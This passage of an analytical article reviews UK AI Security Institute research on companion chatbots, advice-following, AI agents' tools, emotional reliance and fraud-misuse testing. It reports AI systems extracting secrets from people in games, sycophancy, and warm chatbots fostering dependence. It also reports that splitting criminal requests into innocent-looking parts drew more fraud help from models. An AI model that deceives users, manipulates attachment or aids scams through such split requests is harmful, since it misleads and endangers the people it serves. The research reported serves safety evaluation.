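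At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people who used the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they finished the month 6 points keener to seek AI companionship. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, and the warmest one put some people off. Companies usually train chatbots on people's reactions to short conversations, so they may be overestimating how much users will like a friendly one after a month.

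For 23% of participants, sadness at parting from the chatbot rose over the month while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern familiar from addiction research. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. They call the pattern "dependency", which is rather strong for a finding based on trends in a few ratings and not on a clinical diagnosis. Sadness at parting also rose among users of the cold versions, and most of the rise came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

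The month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed their feelings ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the people who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed their feelings stayed the same. This evidence is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

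The trial may understate the risks of companion chatbots because its paid volunteers represented the general population and the researchers monitored their welfare. People who seek out these chatbots may be lonelier and may use them for hours, so they could face greater risks.

### Advice and political information

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

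In the control group, who had talked to an AI about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, so the difference is 16 percentage points. Because both groups talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than a friend or a leaflet. People's accounts of their own behaviour may also be wrong.

More worryingly, over 60% reported following even the highest-stakes advice. But people don't seem to accept all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models over time, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

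Luettgau and colleagues found that discussing a problem with a chatbot brought no lasting gain in well-being over discussing hobbies. They also found no lasting harm, but they had installed a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one such reply. Commercial chatbots may not have this protection, and no one in the trial had the kind of long crisis conversation that has led to lawsuits.

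The most reassuring results concern politics. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In the trials that followed, 2,858 other people researched two of four topics, such as immigration or climate change, and the other two served as a comparison. In the first trial, participants were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and the chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

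"As effectively" is a reasonable but inexact summary, because the study's margin of error ranges from chatbots being about a third less effective than search to their being about 50% more effective. The comparison is also becoming outdated, because the chatbots mostly lacked web search then and search engines now show AI summaries.

In the second trial, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference, which seems to contradict the *Science* study. The most likely explanation is that the trials measured different things. It may be easier to change someone's support for a policy than to make them believe a false statement they have been asked to research.

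### Deception and disclosure

The evidence on deception is thinner. Gausen reports that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets from people in games with 16,000 participants. The participants had an incentive to tell the AI nothing if they realised it was an AI. The games appear to be a version of the social deduction game in AISI's 2025 agenda. The talk gives no success rates for the AI or the human players, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The score also doesn't quite match the team's definition of deception, because a chatbot may get a secret without misleading anyone, by asking good questions rather than posing as a person.

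In 2026 the team added two studies of model behaviour, which are easier to repeat when a new model comes out. RealityTest, a benchmark AISI announced in June, tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. It covers five languages in text and speech, and uses the ways real people try to find out. *Ask Don't Tell*, from April, found that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is. The title suggests a simple remedy, which is to phrase an opinion as a question.

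## Tracking how AI is used and what harm follows

While the Human Influence team runs trials, the Societal Resilience team mostly studies what people and companies already do with AI. It gathers evidence such as software downloads and looks for early signs of large-scale harm. This evidence is weaker than a trial for establishing cause and effect, but it can give warning of events that researchers could not ethically stage, such as AI agents starting a run on a bank.

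The team sends its risk assessments to the British government. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute explained that the team had picked risks that current or near-term AI makes possible, that could do serious harm, and that it could realistically track and reduce. It started with four:

- critical overreliance, where the operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications networks depend so heavily on AI that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures
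- emotional dependence on humanlike AI, with young and vulnerable people most at risk
- fraud and crime, where AI makes scams more convincing and lets criminals run more of them, faster
- financial instability, where AI agents making interconnected decisions in markets increase volatility and could set off a crash

The team planned first to map which sectors, tasks and groups of people use frontier AI, including those using it without approval. It would then measure who is most vulnerable and how individual harms could grow into a wider crisis. After that, it would build systems to monitor these risks as AI spreads, and test remedies ranging from technical safeguards to policy changes. The team has made the most visible progress on mapping. As of October 2026, AISI's blog listed no posts about overreliance on AI in energy grids or telecommunications.

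### Counting the tools of AI agents

The most detailed example of mapping is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a Societal Resilience study from March 2026. It examined 177,436 publicly available tools to find out what agents can do, because an agent can act only through its tools. A model with no way to place an order, for example, can recommend a share but can't buy it.

The tools came from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is an open standard, released in November 2024, for connecting AI agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that packages one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and one for adding appointments. Stein searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred and pages that weren't servers, which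 left 19,388.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three types. As a check, 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
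| Reasoning (analyses data or ideas) | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something outside the agent) | Send cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Although 64% of the tools only read or reason, people mostly download tools that act. Action tools rose from 27% of monthly downloads to 65% over the 16 months. (AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short summary of the study, puts the starting share at 24%.) Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

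Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to regulate than narrow tools. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, but an agent with a browser might use it to read the news or to take all the money from a bank account.

Much of the shift toward action probably consists of programmers letting agents edit files and test websites, so the trend doesn't mean that agents are taking over ordinary work. Tools for software development and other IT tasks made up 67% of the total, and the servers that mainly hosted them received 90% of downloads.

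### What downloads can't show

Stein had download figures for servers but not for individual tools, and so counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If server $s$ has $d_s$ downloads and $n_s$ tools, of which $a_s$ are action tools, then:

$$\text{action share} = \frac{\sum_s d_s a_s}{\sum_s d_s n_s}$$

This formula gives extra weight to servers with many tools. Suppose 100 people download a browser server with 20 tools, 15 of which act, and 500 people download a search server with two tools that only read. The formula gives 1,500 action uses out of 3,000, or 50%, although five-sixths of the downloads were for the search server. The result would be the same even if every agent with the browser server only read web pages. Some of the measured rise in action could therefore reflect the popularity of a few large servers.

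Downloads are also a poor measure of how often people use a server. A developer who installs the same server on ten new virtual machines may add ten downloads, while an office worker who uses a connector built into a chatbot every day adds none. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. IT tools accounted for 80% of the uses Smithery counted, compared with 90% of downloads, which supports that warning.

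The method works better as an early warning. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. This is one example, but it shows how a regulator could spot a new use before it reaches the public.

AISI developed the monitor with the Bank of England, which wants to know whether agents are starting to move money. The number of servers able to make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so the rise is weak evidence that developers are turning to payments in particular. Stein also found that high-stakes financial jobs have more action tools than their stakes would predict. But a job's stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in the number of tools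 between occupations, so this excess doesn't mean much.

An earlier analysis, in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, is more worrying. Researchers sorted more than 1,000 finance servers by how much autonomy they give an agent, and found that servers that let agents carry out transactions made up a growing share of new releases between December 2024 and July 2025. But Stein describes the larger dangers, such as many agents withdrawing money at once, as mostly theoretical.

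Tool counts may not stay useful for long. The share of new servers that show signs of being written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents start writing private tools whenever they need them, there will be nothing public to count. Stein suggests watching agents' actions directly, for example in payment systems.

### Who turns to AI for emotional support

The Trends Report also contains AISI's most widely quoted figures on emotional use of AI. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI's summary rounds the 33% up to "over a third".

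Although emotional dependence is a Societal Resilience priority, these numbers come from the Human Influence team. Kirk and colleagues asked the questions before their month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots began. The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had agreed to join the trial. People who dislike chatbots would be less likely to sign up, so the true national figures may be lower.

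The survey also found that 68% of people who had used AI in this way had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, while only 5% had used an app designed for companionship. A government that regulated only companion apps would therefore miss most of this use. A later survey that AISI supported, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), had similar results. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, most respondents used chatbots for practical tasks, but many also wanted personal advice, emotional support or meaningful conversation.

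Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 frontier models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was slightly warmer than the neutral setting in the trial, so people don't have to look for a friendly chatbot to end up using one.

AISI looked for evidence of dependence in how users of the companion app Character.AI reacted to an outage in June 2025. A Reddit forum for these users, with about 2.5 million members, normally received about 33 posts an hour, but during the outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many posters described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep, and some asked other users for support.

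This works a little like an experiment, because users didn't choose when the service would fail. But any popular service that breaks down attracts complaints, and a comparison with an outage at, say, a video game would have helped to separate dependence from annoyance. The 2.5 million figure also makes the evidence sound larger than it is, since the peak of about a thousand posts an hour came from at most about a thousand people, or 0.04% of the members.

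### Testing help with fraud

Criminals don't usually disclose which AI model they used, so the Societal Resilience team can't study fraud through downloads or surveys. Instead, it tests how much help the models would give. AISI's 2025 agenda described a test based on single requests. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, February 2026) follows a crime through several steps of a conversation.

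The researchers tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. They wrote versions for an amateur, a technically skilled criminal and an organised group, and ran more than 20,000 tests. Law-enforcement experts helped write the scoring rules, which cover whether a criminal could use a reply directly and whether it offers more than a basic web search.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* found that the models gave little help. Of their replies, 88.5% scored low on direct usefulness and 67.5% scored low on information. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist knowledge, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) whose safeguards were weakened or missing. Splitting a criminal request into innocent-looking parts got more help than asking openly.

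AISI concludes that safeguards, rather than a model's general ability, determine the risk. That is a fair reading of these 14 models, but an average across them understates the help a determined criminal could get by choosing the least protected one. The tests also covered only text, and a cloned voice may be far more useful than a well-written email to someone impersonating a chief executive.

### Jobs, the environment and AISI's remit

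The Trends Report leaves out short-term job losses and the environmental harm of AI. This is easy to criticize, because for many people a lost job or a strained electricity supply is a more immediate concern than attachment to a chatbot. AISI explains that it studies social effects closely tied to what AI systems can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

The answer is more convincing for the environment than for jobs. Measuring electricity and water use doesn't require AISI's expertise in testing models, even though more capable models often need more computing power. But whether AI can replace a worker depends directly on its capabilities. AISI had named the labour market as an interest in July 2025, and it published an experiment on productivity at work less than seven weeks after the Trends Report.

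*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) also makes the broader complaint that AISI dropped civil society's concerns when it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. This complaint is overstated, because AISI made emotional dependence a priority five months after the change.

The productivity experiment described in AISI's *AI and the future of work* (February 2026) is the closest of these projects to an economist's work. It came from the AISI-based research arm of the government's Future of Work Unit, not from Societal Resilience. AISI employs at least one economic specialist. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a partner in the research, thanked Rado Shopov, an economic adviser at AISI, when it reposted the results in its own *AI and the future of work* (2026).

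The researchers recruited 500 people and gave them one of four kinds of task found in many occupations: monitoring a process, drafting a technical specification, planning work or interpreting information for others. They randomly assigned some participants to use a language model from early 2025 and the rest to work without AI. On average, AI users scored 25% more points for quality and 61% more points per minute.

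AI may have saved time even though AISI reports no statistically significant difference in the time people took. Points per minute are points divided by minutes, so the two averages imply that AI users took about 22% less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78), but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The results also varied by task. AI improved quality by 22% in monitoring and 23% in drafting, but produced no significant gain in planning. For interpreting information, it cut the time by 42% without a significant change in quality. AISI suggests planning was harder for AI because the task called for open-ended proposals. AI systems also graded the answers and agreed least with human graders on planning, which may also explain the lack of a significant gain there.

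None of this shows whether employers will hire fewer people. A firm whose staff work faster might cut jobs or take on more business, and AISI says it can't be sure that gains on separate tasks add up to large gains across an occupation. In January 2026, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* concluded that the evidence was not yet enough to answer many of the most important policy questions.

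The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), published in June, announced a body modelled on AISI that would take over the Future of Work Unit and its projects. The Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set it up jointly, with the economist Simon Johnson as chair. The institute planned to hire economists from outside government, so an economist who wants to study AI and jobs should probably look there before AISI.

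### Partnerships with Microsoft and ElevenLabs

AISI's agreement with ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, addresses the lack of research on speech. AISI said in *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* (February 2026) that the partners would study how well people can tell an AI from a human in a live voice conversation, and how their belief about who is speaking affects their trust and behaviour. The answers could matter for both fraud and companionship. ElevenLabs says the partnership will last three years. In June, the UK government and ElevenLabs agreed to deepen the research in their *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), which is voluntary and not legally binding.

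The Microsoft agreement is vaguer. In *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* (May 2026), AISI promised research on how conversational AI interacts with users "in sensitive contexts", alongside work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. AISI didn't say which contexts or whether Microsoft would share records of real conversations.

Such records would be especially valuable to the Societal Resilience team, which has had to rely on downloads and forum posts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed to share insights with the AI Economics Institute about how people use AI across the British economy, and more than 20 large employers have signed up to share data with it on AI in their workplaces. AISI is less able to insist on similar terms, since even its early access to new models has been under threat, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.
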